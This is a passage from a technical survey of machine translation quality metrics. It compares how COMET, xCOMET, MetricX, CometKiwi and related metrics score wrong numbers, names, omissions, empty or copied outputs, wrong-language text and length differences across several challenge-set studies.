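COMET-MQM did not reliably order pairs in which the altered version lacked only its punctuation. On these, τ was 0.235, which means it ordered about 62% of pairs correctly. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the cause is the MQM training data, in which minor punctuation errors carry very little penalty. If so, the metric learned its raters' priorities, and its low sensitivity to punctuation is closer to a design choice than to a blind spot. This explanation doesn't work for the low deduction for wrong numbers, which would normally count as major errors in MQM.

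### Other metrics and subtler errors

Learned metrics other than COMET also deduct little for a wrong number. *DEMETR* (2022), a diagnostic study that inserts one error at a time into translations, compared several learned metrics on a common measure of sensitivity. Their sensitivity to an incorrect number ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07. When the translation was replaced with an unrelated one or its words were shuffled, the range was 0.44 to 2.20 for all but one metric.

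Only COMET-QE had a different imbalance. It was more sensitive to a repeated word (0.46 to 0.72) or two swapped words (0.41) than to a replaced name or a negated sentence (both 0.16). A wrong name or an unwanted "not" can reverse what the reader learns, whereas a repeated word is ugly but harmless.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer metrics on texts far from their training data. Scholars of Classical Chinese chose eight kinds of error that would mislead a reader of the English. The test also includes three kinds of acceptable change, so errors can be compared with harmless rewording, which many tests of single errors don't allow. It has 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with an acceptable change.

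| Change to the translation | COMET-22 | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: wrong word ("pigeon" for "crow") | −0.17 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Error: wrong title ("king" for "duke") | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Error: wrong tense | −0.45 | −0.32 | −0.15 |
| Error: modern Chinese instead of English | +2.08 | +0.97 | −1.27 |
| Acceptable: space removed from a name | −0.53 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Acceptable: Chinese characters added after a name | −0.49 | −0.63 | −0.31 |
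| Acceptable: sentence divided differently | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.56 |

In this table, higher values mean larger deductions. Quinjica and colleagues interpret a negative value as a rise in the score. However, they standardized the changes within each metric, which normally involves subtracting the average change. If they did so, a negative value would mean only that the deduction was smaller than average for that metric. Comparisons within a column are valid under either interpretation.

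COMET-22 deducts no more for turning a duke into a king than for adding Chinese characters after a name. xCOMET deducts about as much for a wrong tense as for a missing space in a name. MetricX-24 separates errors from harmless changes somewhat better, but of all eleven changes, it deducts least for output in modern Chinese instead of English. The test has no category for wrong numbers, so it can't show whether the newer metrics deduct more for those than COMET-DA did.

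### When the error is in the reference

The errors discussed so far were in the translation being evaluated, but pseudo-references and some human references also contain errors. For a set of Chinese TED talks, Freitag and colleagues found that the original English reference averaged 5.52 MQM points per segment, more than the equivalent of one major error, and that raters ranked it below every machine translation. COMET-MQM ordered only 40% of system pairs the same way as the raters when it used this reference, compared with 67% when it used a new, much better one.

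Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, deliberately damaged reference translations to find out which errors matter. They applied seven kinds of damage to human-edited German, Chinese and Korean translations of 705 English segments. They then scored the same machine translation against the clean reference and again against the damaged one.

Their main measure is the violation rate, the share of segments in which the damaged reference produces the higher score:

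$$\nu = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, M(h_i, r_i) < M(h_i, \tilde r_i) \,\big]$$

Here $h_i$ is the machine translation of segment $i$, $r_i$ is the clean reference and $\tilde r_i$ is the damaged one. $M$ is the metric, with the sign reversed for MetricX, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Three of the study's eight metrics are QE metrics, which have no violation rate and serve only as a fixed point of comparison.

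A low violation rate shows that a metric reacts to a mismatch between translation and reference, which the sensitivity analysis also measured in a different way. Kim and colleagues treat a low rate as a sign of robustness, but a robust metric could have a high one. If a metric checked everything against the source and ignored a wrong name in the reference, it would give nearly the same score whether that name was right or wrong, and tiny random differences could then produce many violations.

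The table gives the violation rates of three metrics, averaged over the language pairs. For the two learned metrics, it also gives the average drop in score, in each metric's own units.

| Damage to the reference | chrF, rate | xCOMET-XXL, rate | xCOMET-XXL, fall | MetricX-24-XXL, rate | MetricX-24-XXL, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.326 | 0.01 | 8.10 |
| Source words copied in | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.368 | 0.01 | 9.56 |
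| Wrong language | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.176 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Neighbouring sentence instead | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.463 | 0.04 | 7.11 |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.123 | 0.00 | 7.23 |
| Negation reversed | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.073 | 0.04 | 1.16 |
| Names swapped | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.060 | 0.23 | 1.18 |

Reversing a negation lowers the scores of both learned metrics in more than nine segments out of ten, but only slightly. xCOMET's score falls by 0.073, compared with 0.463 for a neighbouring sentence with an entirely different meaning. This resembles COMET's result for numbers, where the score nearly always moved in the right direction but not far. Results are less favourable on challenge sets with negation errors from real translation systems.

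Wrong-language references produce more violations. MetricX-24 lowers its score by only 0.78 when, for instance, a Chinese translation replaces the German reference, compared with 7.11 when the neighbouring sentence replaces it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the multilingual networks inside both metrics, which represent sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. The effect is strongest in short segments. For English to German, xCOMET scores against wrong-language references averaged about 0.83 for the shortest references and 0.24 for the longest.

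This tolerance of the wrong language does limited harm when only the reference is affected, because a correct translation in another language still conveys what the source means. It is more dangerous when the translation itself is in the wrong language, as in the Classical Chinese test or the Chinese output that CometKiwi selected for Icelandic.

### How REBEAL built its name swaps

Swapped names have the highest violation rates, at 0.27 for xCOMET and 0.23 for MetricX-24. The rates rise to 0.38 and 0.30 where the fewest names were swapped, and fall to 0.09 and 0.12 where the most were. Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a swapped name and that a single swap is the hardest to detect.

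The chrF result casts doubt on this reading. The score rose in 98% of segments, by 43 points on average, when the reference contained the wrong names. Replacing a correct name in the reference should reduce the number of matching character sequences or leave it about the same. The replacement could add a few matches by accident, but that is unlikely to raise the score by 43 points.

An example in the paper suggests that the name swap changed more than names. The clean German reference, "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden" (roughly, "when it is charged, I have a runtime of about 4 hours"), contains no name. The version with "swapped" names, "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", inserts the surname Weber and rewords the rest of the sentence. The printed instructions to the language model GPT-5.5 are only to provide replacement names, so the new wording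 must have come from somewhere else.

The swaps may have been made in a different translation, perhaps even the machine translation that the metrics then scored. This would explain why chrF rose most where the fewest names changed (by 49 points) and least where the most did (by 33), since each further swap would remove matches from an otherwise very similar text. The paper doesn't confirm this. Its annotators almost always preferred the clean reference, which shows that the damaged references are worse, but not that only the names differ.

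If the damaged references are closer in wording to the translation, a violation means that the similar wording raised the score more than the wrong names lowered it. The learned metrics would then look better than the paper suggests, because their average scores fell despite the closer wording. The rates of 0.27 and 0.23 therefore don't measure sensitivity to names alone. Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment, which changed only the name, gives stronger evidence, though only for an older version of COMET.

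### Effects on whole rankings

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems with clean and damaged references and counted how many of the 36 pairs changed order.

| Damage to the reference | chrF | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 0–1 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Names swapped | 6–8 | 2–3 | 1–3 |

The ranges cover the three language pairs. None of the other five kinds of damage changed the order of more than two pairs. The doubts about the name swaps apply here too, so the wrong-language references are the better evidence that damaged references can change a learned metric's ranking. Wrong-language references are probably rare in practice, but human references often contain some error. In the WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2024, raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair.

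Comparing a metric's score with that of a related QE metric can expose some bad references. A large gap between the two scores identified copied source text and neighbouring sentences well, scoring 0.85 to 0.88 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For swapped names, the gap between xCOMET and its QE counterpart did no better than chance (0.52).

Finally, Kim and colleagues looked at errors that occurred naturally. WMT 2024 had two human translations from English to German. They used the first as the reference and scored the second on 288 segments where raters had found no error in the second. The average xCOMET score was 0.961 where the reference was also free of errors and 0.910 where it was flawed. The average score from CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, fell further, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references were evidently harder or unusual in some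 other way, so the lower xCOMET scores are not evidence that the flaws caused the drop.

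## Tests with omitted, invented, copied and empty translations

Translation systems drop whole phrases, add phrases that the source does not support, leave passages in the source language, and occasionally return nothing. Researchers test metrics on these errors with challenge sets, which pair a good translation with one that contains a known error. The metric passes if it scores the good translation higher.

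### What a correctly ordered pair can show

Suppose a metric deducts $p$ points for the error, and the incorrect translation gains $g$ points over the good one for other reasons, such as wording closer to the reference. The difference between the two scores is then

$$M(\text{good}) - M(\text{incorrect}) = p - g$$

and the metric passes whenever $p$ exceeds $g$. In the WMT21 test of altered numbers, $g$ was zero, so the smallest deduction was enough. A metric could pass such tests even if it deducted more for a missing comma than for a wrong dose of medicine, because no pair sets one error against the other. In an MBR pool, a candidate with the wrong dose may well compete with one that merely lacks a comma. A utility therefore has to deduct roughly in proportion to the harm, and a correctly ordered pair is weak evidence that it does.

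*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a challenge set of 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, covering 68 kinds of error, or "phenomena". Many examples are harder to judge because the good translation has small flaws of its own, or because it differs from the incorrect one in wording as well as in the error.

The tests with altered numbers and names have three levels of difficulty. In one example, the reference lists Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. At the easiest level, the incorrect translation is the good translation with "Madonna" changed to "Garza", so $g$ is zero. At the second level, the incorrect translation is the reference with the name changed, and the good translation closely follows the reference. At the hardest level, the incorrect translation is again the altered reference, but the good translation is a free but correct paraphrase: "The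 record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though." Here $g$ is large for any metric that rewards overlap with the reference. From the first level to the third, the results of reference-based metrics fell much more steeply than those of QE metrics, which don't use a reference.

ACES uses the same τ as the WMT21 test and counts ties as failures. The tables below show τ as the percentage of pairs that a metric ordered correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

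### Omissions and additions

Amrhein and colleagues made the omission examples with a script that removes a phrase from the source and translates both the full and the shortened version. One full translation lists a cruise "to interesting cities on the Danube" and, separately, a boat trip on the Erie Canal. The translation of the shortened source has only "a cruise or boat ride along the Erie Canal". This short translation is wrong when paired with the full source and the original reference, because it omits content. For the addition examples, they used the shortened source and deleted the same phrase from the reference, which makes the long translation wrong.

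| Metric, 2022 round | Omission | Addition | Untranslated text | Hallucination | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 72% | 87% | 68% | 29% | 83% |
| chrF | 89% | 82% | 89% | 43% | 85% |
| BLEURT-20 | 91% | 72% | 87% | 57% | 77% |
| COMET-20 | 90% | 72% | 87% | 51% | 52% |
| COMET-22 | 90% | 67% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| MetricX (2022, largest MQM version) | 77% | 45% | 83% | 86% | 34% |
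| COMET-QE | 70% | 23% | 57% | 65% | 25% |
| CometKiwi | 92% | 68% | 62% | 75% | 32% |

Most learned metrics score the correct translation higher in around 90% of omission pairs. Every learned metric does worse on the addition pairs, which are of the same kind but with the roles reversed, so that the shorter text is correct. COMET-QE is the most extreme case: it scored the longer text higher in about 70% of the omission pairs, where the longer text was right, and failed to score the shorter text higher in 77% of the addition pairs, where the longer text was wrong. Its omission result is therefore almost no evidence of whether it detects missing content, because a metric that simply gave fuller sentences higher scores would get much the same result.

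In the addition examples, deleting a phrase from the source and the reference can leave both slightly unnatural, which may put the shorter translation at a disadvantage. However, this affects all metrics alike, and BLEU still scored 87%.

### Numbers, names and other invented details

The hallucination column covers wrong dates, numbers, names and units, nonsense words, and invented words from real translations. COMET-20 did no better than guessing. COMET-22 and the 2022 MetricX did much better, scoring 73% and 86%.

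BLEU and chrF fell below 50%, which seems to conflict with how heavily they penalized wrong numbers in the sensitivity analysis. That analysis changed only the number. In ACES, the incorrect translation is often the reference with one detail altered, so it matches the reference almost perfectly, and a single mismatch cannot offset that advantage.

The category also includes some very hard cases. If the source gives a length of 100 feet, the metric should accept "30.5 metres" and reject "100 metres". Amrhein and colleagues say current metrics cannot do this. The column therefore shows only roughly how metrics score invented details, and it is a poor measure of their sensitivity to an ordinary wrong number.

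Two further tests show how much the reference-based metrics depended on matching the reference's words. The first used mistakes by real translation systems. In one example, about a feathered dinosaur, a system wrote "crumbs" where the reference has "claws". The good translation corrected this either to "claws" or to the synonym "talons". Across such examples, the τ of reference-based metrics was 0.22 lower with the synonym, which means their share of correct rankings fell by 11 percentage points. QE metrics showed no such loss. In the second test, on words left untranslated, the τ of reference-based metrics was 0.44 lower with the synonym.

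The second test swaps details within a sentence. For example, a man who spoke in Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936 becomes one who spoke in Zurich in 1932 and Oslo in 1936. The altered sentence still contains every word of the reference. Reference-based metrics scored the correct translation higher in only about 53% of such pairs, compared with 62% for QE metrics.

Accuracy on nonsense words varied by language. COMET-20 ranked translations correctly in 85% of German-to-English examples, but in only 34% of examples from a group of language pairs that included Japanese or Korean and were absent from its training data. COMET-22 scored 85% and 59%.

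ACES has no category for negation. The closest is a set of translation pairs in which a script replaces a noun with its antonym. From German to English, BLEURT-20 ordered 51% of these pairs correctly and COMET-20 58%, while COMET-22 and CometKiwi both reached 87%. This suggests that metrics got better at detecting reversed meanings between 2020 and 2022, but a dropped "not" may be easier to miss than an antonym, which changes a word that carries much of the content.

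### The 2023 round

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in *ACES*, ran the same examples through 33 metrics, including several new ones.

| Metric, 2023 round | Omission | Addition | Untranslated text | Hallucination | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 91% | 65% | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| CometKiwi | 96% | 77% | 45% | 73% | 35% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 91% | 68% | 71% | 77% | 23% |
| xCOMET (ensemble) | 89% | 66% | 69% | 78% | 29% |
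| xCOMET-XXL | 71% | 44% | 62% | 77% | 25% |
| MetricX-23 | 78% | 49% | 74% | 83% | 26% |
| MetricX-23-QE | 84% | 52% | 69% | 80% | 15% |

The newer metrics handle invented details better than COMET-20, but the imbalance between omission and addition persists, and MetricX-23 performs at chance on additions. Larger size alone did not help much, as two versions of CometKiwi with larger encoders scored slightly lower overall than the original on the examples that both rounds had processed identically.

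COMET-22's results differ greatly between the two tables. On hallucination it dropped from 73% to 56%. Amrhein and colleagues report that a change in text processing altered the scores of about 7% of the examples, but this can't be the main reason, since BLEURT-20 and chrF got nearly identical hallucination results in both years. Perhaps the two rounds used different models, as the name COMET-22 refers to both an ensemble of several networks and a single network trained on DA scores. If the 2023 figures belong to the single network, the good 2022 results do not apply to it.

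ACES also combines its categories into one total:

$$5\,(\tau_{\text{add}} + \tau_{\text{omit}} + \tau_{\text{mistr}} + \tau_{\text{specific}} + \tau_{\text{general}}) + \tau_{\text{untr}} + \tau_{\text{keep}} + \tau_{\text{world}} + \tau_{\text{lang}} + 0.1\,\tau_{\text{punct}}$$

The first group covers additions, omissions, mistranslations, and words that are too specific or too general. The categories with a weight of 1 are untranslated text, text that was translated but should not have been (such as song titles), real-world knowledge, and output in the wrong language. Punctuation has the lowest weight. Untranslated and wrong-language text have a low weight because language detection software can find them. A metric can therefore have a high total despite a weakness that matters for decoding. CometKiwi had the highest total in 2023, at 17.95 out of a possible 29.1, although it ordered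 fewer than half of the untranslated pairs correctly.

### Repeated, added and missing words in DEMETR

*DEMETR* covers fewer languages than ACES, with translations from ten languages into English, but people checked every example. It contains about 31,000 translations, each altered in exactly one of 35 ways. The study's main COMET model is the one called COMET-MQM above.

| Metric | Critical errors | Major errors | Minor errors |
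|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3% | 83.4% | 72.5% |
| chrF | 91.1% | 90.9% | 81.2% |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| COMET-MQM | 96.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| COMET-QE | 84.5% | 76.7% | 89.9% |

The critical errors include missing verbs, nouns, subjects and names, reversed negation, and wrong numbers. COMET-MQM ordered 96% of these pairs correctly, so it is another metric that passes pair tests on errors it misses in decoding. Many of the omissions are also easier to detect than those in ACES because they break the grammar. Removing the subject from "His research shows" leaves "His shows", whereas the shortened sentence about the cruise still reads well.

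To get beyond pass and fail, *DEMETR* divides the deduction for an error by the deduction for an almost empty translation:

$$z = \frac{M(r,t) - M(r,t')}{M(r,t) - M(r,\varnothing)}$$

Here $t$ is the translation, $t'$ the altered version and $r$ the reference. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a single full stop, because most of the metrics do not accept an empty string. A value of 0.1 means the error lowers the score a tenth as much as replacing the whole translation with a full stop.

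By this measure, the penalty for adding one word that changes the meaning, such as turning "Plants look their best" into "Power plants look their best", was between 0.032 and 0.12, depending on the metric. The penalty for repeating the last word four times was between 0.086 and 0.72. COMET-MQM and COMET-QE both penalized the repetition more than the added word, although readers can ignore repeated words and have no way of knowing that "power" should not be there.

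COMET-QE scored the real translation higher than an unrelated English sentence only about half the time. It also scored 88% of translations higher without their final punctuation mark.

ACES and *DEMETR* are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have replaced most of the metrics they tested. The WMT competitions still include challenge sets, however. WMT's *Task description* for 2026 invites new ones and lists two from 2025, one covering low-quality output, empty strings and language variants, and the other covering African languages.

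### Scores for empty lines and random sentences

Pair tests use a useless output only as the worse half of a comparison. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the scores that such outputs receive. They replaced the WMT 2023 translations of an anonymous online system with empty lines, then with human-written sentences from an unrelated test set, and then with those sentences in scrambled word order. They scored the results with two metrics, the single-network version of COMET-22 and CometKiwi, which both give scores between 0 and 1.

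| Output | COMET-22, English–German | COMET-22, German–English | CometKiwi, English–German | CometKiwi, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Empty line | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Random sentence | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Random sentence, scrambled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

An empty translation should get zero under the rules for direct assessment because it conveys nothing. COMET-22 gave it more than a third of a point, about the same as a fluent sentence on another subject. CometKiwi gave empty English output 0.537, which is closer to its score for a real translation than to zero.

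Real translations nearly always scored higher than empty lines, and as long as they do, a high average score for empty lines need not affect decisions. Over eight translation directions, COMET-22 scored 21 of 12,861 real translations below an empty line for the same source, and CometKiwi scored 25 below, about 0.2% in each case. The highest rate was CometKiwi's from German to English, where 8 of 550 translations (1.5%) scored below an empty line. Zouhar and colleagues do not show these translations, so some may have been bad enough to merit the lower score.

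COMET also gave empty translations different scores for different sources. An empty translation always has the same vector $h$, but COMET compares $h$ with the vectors of the source and the reference, which change from sentence to sentence. The regression layer therefore receives a different input each time and can produce a different score. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that the training data contained no empty translations with a human score of zero. If so, the network was never trained to ignore these differences.

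The metric did learn which texts tend to get good ratings. Some sources are harder to translate than others, and earlier studies found that a model given only the source can predict human ratings to some extent. Zouhar and colleagues demonstrated the effect by retraining COMET without the lowest quarter of the English-to-German ratings, which raised the average score of the same German test translations from 0.770 to 0.790.

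In another experiment, they prefixed each training translation with the year of its WMT competition. Average ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. The retrained metric scored the same test set 0.737 when it was tagged "2019" and 0.749 when it was tagged "2021". When a translation is empty, the metric has little besides such learned expectations on which to base its score.

This matters less for decoding than for evaluation, because all candidates for a sentence share one source, and an expectation based on the source raises or lowers their scores together. But an expectation based on the translation, such as a style or topic that usually received high ratings, could favour one candidate over another.

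### The MSLC24 stress set and a metric that explains its scores

In *MSLC24*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024) compiled a broader collection of problem cases, including very poor translations, empty strings, and text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used this collection to compare a new metric with established ones, and added 50 sentences unrelated to the source.

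Remedy-R is a language model that first writes a short analysis of a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, and then gives a score from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. In each training step it scored two translations of the same source, and the reward was

$$r = r_{\text{rank}}\,(1 - \beta\psi)$$

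where $r_{\text{rank}}$ is 1 if the model ranked the two translations as the human raters did and 0 if not. The term $\psi$ grows with the distance between the model's scores and the human scores, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts. The training data were about 60,000 pairs with MQM ratings and contained no artificial errors.

The table gives average scores, computed with a reference for every metric except CometKiwi, which does not use one. Scores range from 0 to 100, except for MetricX-24, where 0 is best and 25 is worst.

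| Output | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX-24 (errors) | Remedy-R 7B | Remedy-R 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 57.0 | 54.9 | 73.8 | 9.59 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Text for an empty source | 58.8 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 5.85 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Copied source | 69.9 | 52.2 | 82.0 | 12.59 | 76.9 | 2.8 |
| Wrong language | 67.8 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 3.06 | 43.7 | 8.3 |
| Mixed languages | 65.6 | 78.8 | 71.8 | 10.08 | 60.6 | 46.0 |
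| Unrelated text | 45.2 | 42.0 | 20.3 | 24.15 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A mixed-language translation still conveys the meaning, so it deserves a middling score. The other test outputs should score near the bottom. The largest Remedy-R model (32 billion parameters) comes close to this, but xCOMET gives an empty translation 74 and a copied source 82. MetricX-24 gives output in the wrong language an error score of 3.06, less than the penalty for one major error.

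MetricX-24 scores unrelated text close to 25, the worst possible score. This is consistent with its training data, which included artificial examples of fluent but unrelated translations (*MetricX-24*, 2024). But as Tan and colleagues point out, neither MetricX-24 nor xCOMET scores empty output close to the worst possible score, even though the artificial training data of both metrics covered empty or hallucinated translations.

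The comparison doesn't include scores for good translations of the same texts, so it can't show how far xCOMET's 82 is below a normal score. COMET-22's average for empty translations, 57, is also much higher than the 0.34 to 0.39 that Zouhar and colleagues found. Different texts, languages or model versions could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, one average doesn't reliably show how the metric scores empty output in general.

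Remedy-R's low scores for bad output also don't prove that its special training is necessary. GEMBA-ESA, which simply prompts GPT-4 for errors and a score, gave every kind of output in the table between 1 and 18, including mixed-language translations, which it arguably penalized too much.

Remedy-R would not obviously make a better utility, either. On the WMT 2022 data, its largest model ranked whole systems more accurately than the COMET-22 ensemble (91.6% against 83.9%) but was slightly less accurate on individual segments (55.2% against 57.3%). Segment accuracy matters more for decoding, which chooses between translations of a single segment. The segment measure favours metrics with finely graded scores, so the true difference at that level may be smaller.

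### Why a copied source can score well

COMET can compare a German source with an English translation because its multilingual encoder produces similar vectors for sentences with the same meaning in either language. A good translation has a vector $h$ close to the source vector $s$, and the regression layer learns to associate a small difference $|h-s|$ with a usually high rating.

If the translation is a copy of the source, then $h = s$ and the difference is exactly zero, which no genuine translation can achieve. A person would see that the text is in the wrong language, but the metric's input doesn't specify the target language. The metric can penalize the copy only if $h$ retains some trace of the language and that trace went with low ratings in the training data.

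This explains why several QE metrics in the 2022 ACES round almost always scored a copied source above a real translation. A reference helps because it is in the right language, and it also reduces the influence of the source. Amrhein and colleagues tested this with ambiguous references, such as "the baker" where the German source specifies a woman. When only the source showed which translation was right, COMET-20 scored the correct one higher in about 55% of cases and CometKiwi in 84%. Relying less on the source lowers accuracy in that test, but it protects a metric against copies.

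A reference only partly protects a metric against copied source text. Most reference-based metrics in ACES score the copy below the real translation, yet xCOMET, with a reference, still gave copies 82 out of 100 on average. The encoder removes much of the difference between languages, so a copied source resembles the reference far more than an unrelated sentence does. In the MSLC24 results, COMET-22, xCOMET and MetricX-24 rate copied sources well above unrelated text.

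Output in a third language benefits in the same way. Zouhar and colleagues took translations of the same English sentences into three languages, swapped them between the languages, and scored them with COMET-22.

| Required language | Correct language | Wrong but related | Wrong and unrelated | Random sentence in the required language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.853 | 0.797 (Ukrainian) | 0.536 (Chinese) | 0.463 |
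| Ukrainian | 0.832 | 0.807 (Russian) | 0.540 (Chinese) | 0.472 |

Replacing Ukrainian text with Russian lowered scores by only 0.025 on average. Kim and colleagues found the same tolerance when the reference was in the wrong language. The ACES test of this error compares a human translation in the wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, with a machine translation in the right one. A QE metric that isn't told the target language is arguably right to score the human translation higher, so its low result reflects missing information more than a poor assessment of quality.

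Naming the language in the prompt does not always stop a metric from giving untranslated text a high score. The prompt used to train Remedy-R specifies both languages and lists untranslated text among the errors to penalize. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, still gave copied sources a score of 77 with a reference and 90 without one, while the largest gave them 3 and 1.

### Which of these outputs can turn up among sampled candidates

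None of these studies counted how often such outputs occur in an MBR pool, but other experiments give some indication. Omissions, additions and wrong details are ordinary translation errors, and random sampling makes them more frequent. Translations with these errors are the most likely to be selected, because the rest of the sentence can be excellent.

Translation systems can copy the source if their training data contain untranslated text, as in Müller and Sennrich's experiment, or if they are weak. MBR decoding is unlikely to select a copy if most samples are real translations. COMET-DA scored a copy at least 0.593 below the reference, more than five times the typical difference between two good translations. QE reranking lacks this protection because it has no pseudo-references, and a model trained directly to maximize a metric can learn to repeat the source.

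Output in the wrong language or a mix of languages is a realistic risk with multilingual systems and general-purpose language models, as when CometKiwi selected Chinese output for Icelandic. In MBR decoding, comparison with the other samples should heavily penalize Chinese output, but penalize output in a closely related language much less. In that case, a deduction of 0.025 could easily be smaller than the gain from better wording.

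Sampling can also produce empty translations. Suppose a translation model gives the empty string a probability of 0.1%. The chance that a pool of 100 samples contains at least one empty translation is then $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 10%. For a pool of 1,024, it is about 64%. An empty candidate would rarely be selected, since its score is usually far below that of a real translation.

Fluent but unrelated text is rare in a candidate pool, except when the source comes from an unfamiliar domain. Scrambled human sentences are a purely artificial test, and a system produces text for an empty source only if someone gives it blank lines.

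Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving a score of zero to empty output and to output that a language detector assigns to the wrong language. The same checks could remove such candidates before decoding, though a detector may confuse closely related languages. Neither check would detect a missing phrase, an invented phrase or a wrong year.

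## Whether metrics prefer shorter or longer translations

In the ACES pairs for omission and addition, the longer text also had more content, so a metric's scores could reflect either content or length. Separating the two requires texts that differ in length but not in quality. If a metric's scores change with length on such texts, it has a length bias.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, looked for this bias in QE metrics. They start from the usual statistical definition:

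$$\text{Bias}(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the true quality, $\hat\theta$ is the metric's prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. A metric has a length bias if its bias changes as texts get longer even though $\theta$ stays the same. A bias of the same size at every length would not affect the choice between two texts.

The study covers English and ten other languages, including German, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Its first version appeared in October 2025 and tested four QE metrics. A later revision changed some of the conclusions and tested six metrics: three learned metrics (MetricX-24 QE, CometKiwi and xCOMET-XL) and three general-purpose language models prompted to mark MQM errors.

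### Longer passages without errors

For the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues took translations from English that human experts had corrected, and assumed these were error-free. They scored the first segment (one or two sentences) of each document, then the first two segments joined together, and so on up to five. Since no passage should contain an error, the score should not change with length.

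Average scores from both metrics fell in every language as passages grew from one segment to five. MetricX-24 QE dropped by 4.0 to 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the language, and CometKiwi by 1.5 to 5.6. On MetricX's own error scale, its drop is 1 to 2 points, the penalty for one or two minor errors. MetricX scored the longest passage lower than the first segment in 80% of 472 documents, with rates from 69% for Arabic to 91% for Japanese.

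Some of this drop may reflect real errors. WMT raters have found errors in many human references, and if a few of the corrected segments also contain small errors, a metric that adds up penalties should deduct more for five segments than for one. False alarms add up too, so a metric that wrongly deducts 0.3 points from every segment would deduct 1.5 from five, even if length itself had no effect on its scores. That counts as length bias under the definition above, but it would do little harm in decoding, because all candidates translate the same source and would trigger roughly the same number of false alarms.

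Even if translation length caused the whole drop, the effect on a single sentence would be small. Adding four segments worsened the score by 1 to 2 MetricX points, or 0.25 to 0.5 points per segment. A candidate 10% longer than another would then score 0.025 to 0.05 points worse. In the Chinese customer's order example, MetricX scored the mistranslation 0.40 points better, so a length penalty this small would usually matter only between candidates with nearly equal scores.

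In a follow-up on German and Chinese, Zhang and colleagues put one error into the first segment and again added correct segments. A major error made MetricX's score change less as the passage grew, while a minor error had little effect on that change. They suggest that a major error is a strong enough signal to outweigh length. If so, length bias mainly affects the choice between good candidates.

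### Two translations of the same passage

The second experiment is closer to decoding. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write five differently worded translations of each passage, kept the shortest and the longest, and checked by hand that both were valid. An unbiased metric should prefer the shorter translation half the time. The table counts a tie as half a preference for each translation.

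| Metric or language model | Pairs scored | Ties | Shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 1,759 | 0.5% | 54.2% |
| CometKiwi | 1,759 | 0.0% | 55.3% |
| xCOMET-XL | 1,759 | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 731 | 14.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 940 | 18.2% | 49.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1,759 | 11.7% | 41.5% |

All three learned metrics slightly favour shorter translations. When Zhang and colleagues averaged over languages for each direction of translation, the learned metrics scored the shorter text higher in 50.4% to 60.4% of cases. The first version of the study had reported 55% to 64%. Some of the revised averages are close to the 50% expected by chance. With about 850 pairs per direction, chance can easily move a percentage by 3 points either way, so 50.4% is no evidence of a bias.

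The preference should grow with the difference in length. The next table adds up the published results for the ten languages, leaving out a few groups with fewer than five pairs.

| Metric and direction | Up to 20 tokens longer | 20–40 tokens longer | More than 40 tokens longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE, from English | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| MetricX-24 QE, into English | 51% | 54% | 47% |
| CometKiwi, from English | 50% | 47% | 55% |
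| CometKiwi, into English | 53% | 69% | 73% |

CometKiwi shows the clearest trend, on translations into English. For Japanese to English, it scored the shorter translation higher in 61% of the pairs with the smallest gap and in all six pairs with the largest. MetricX shows a weaker trend on translations from English and none on translations into English. The percentages in the last column are rough because each row has only 99 to 147 pairs there.

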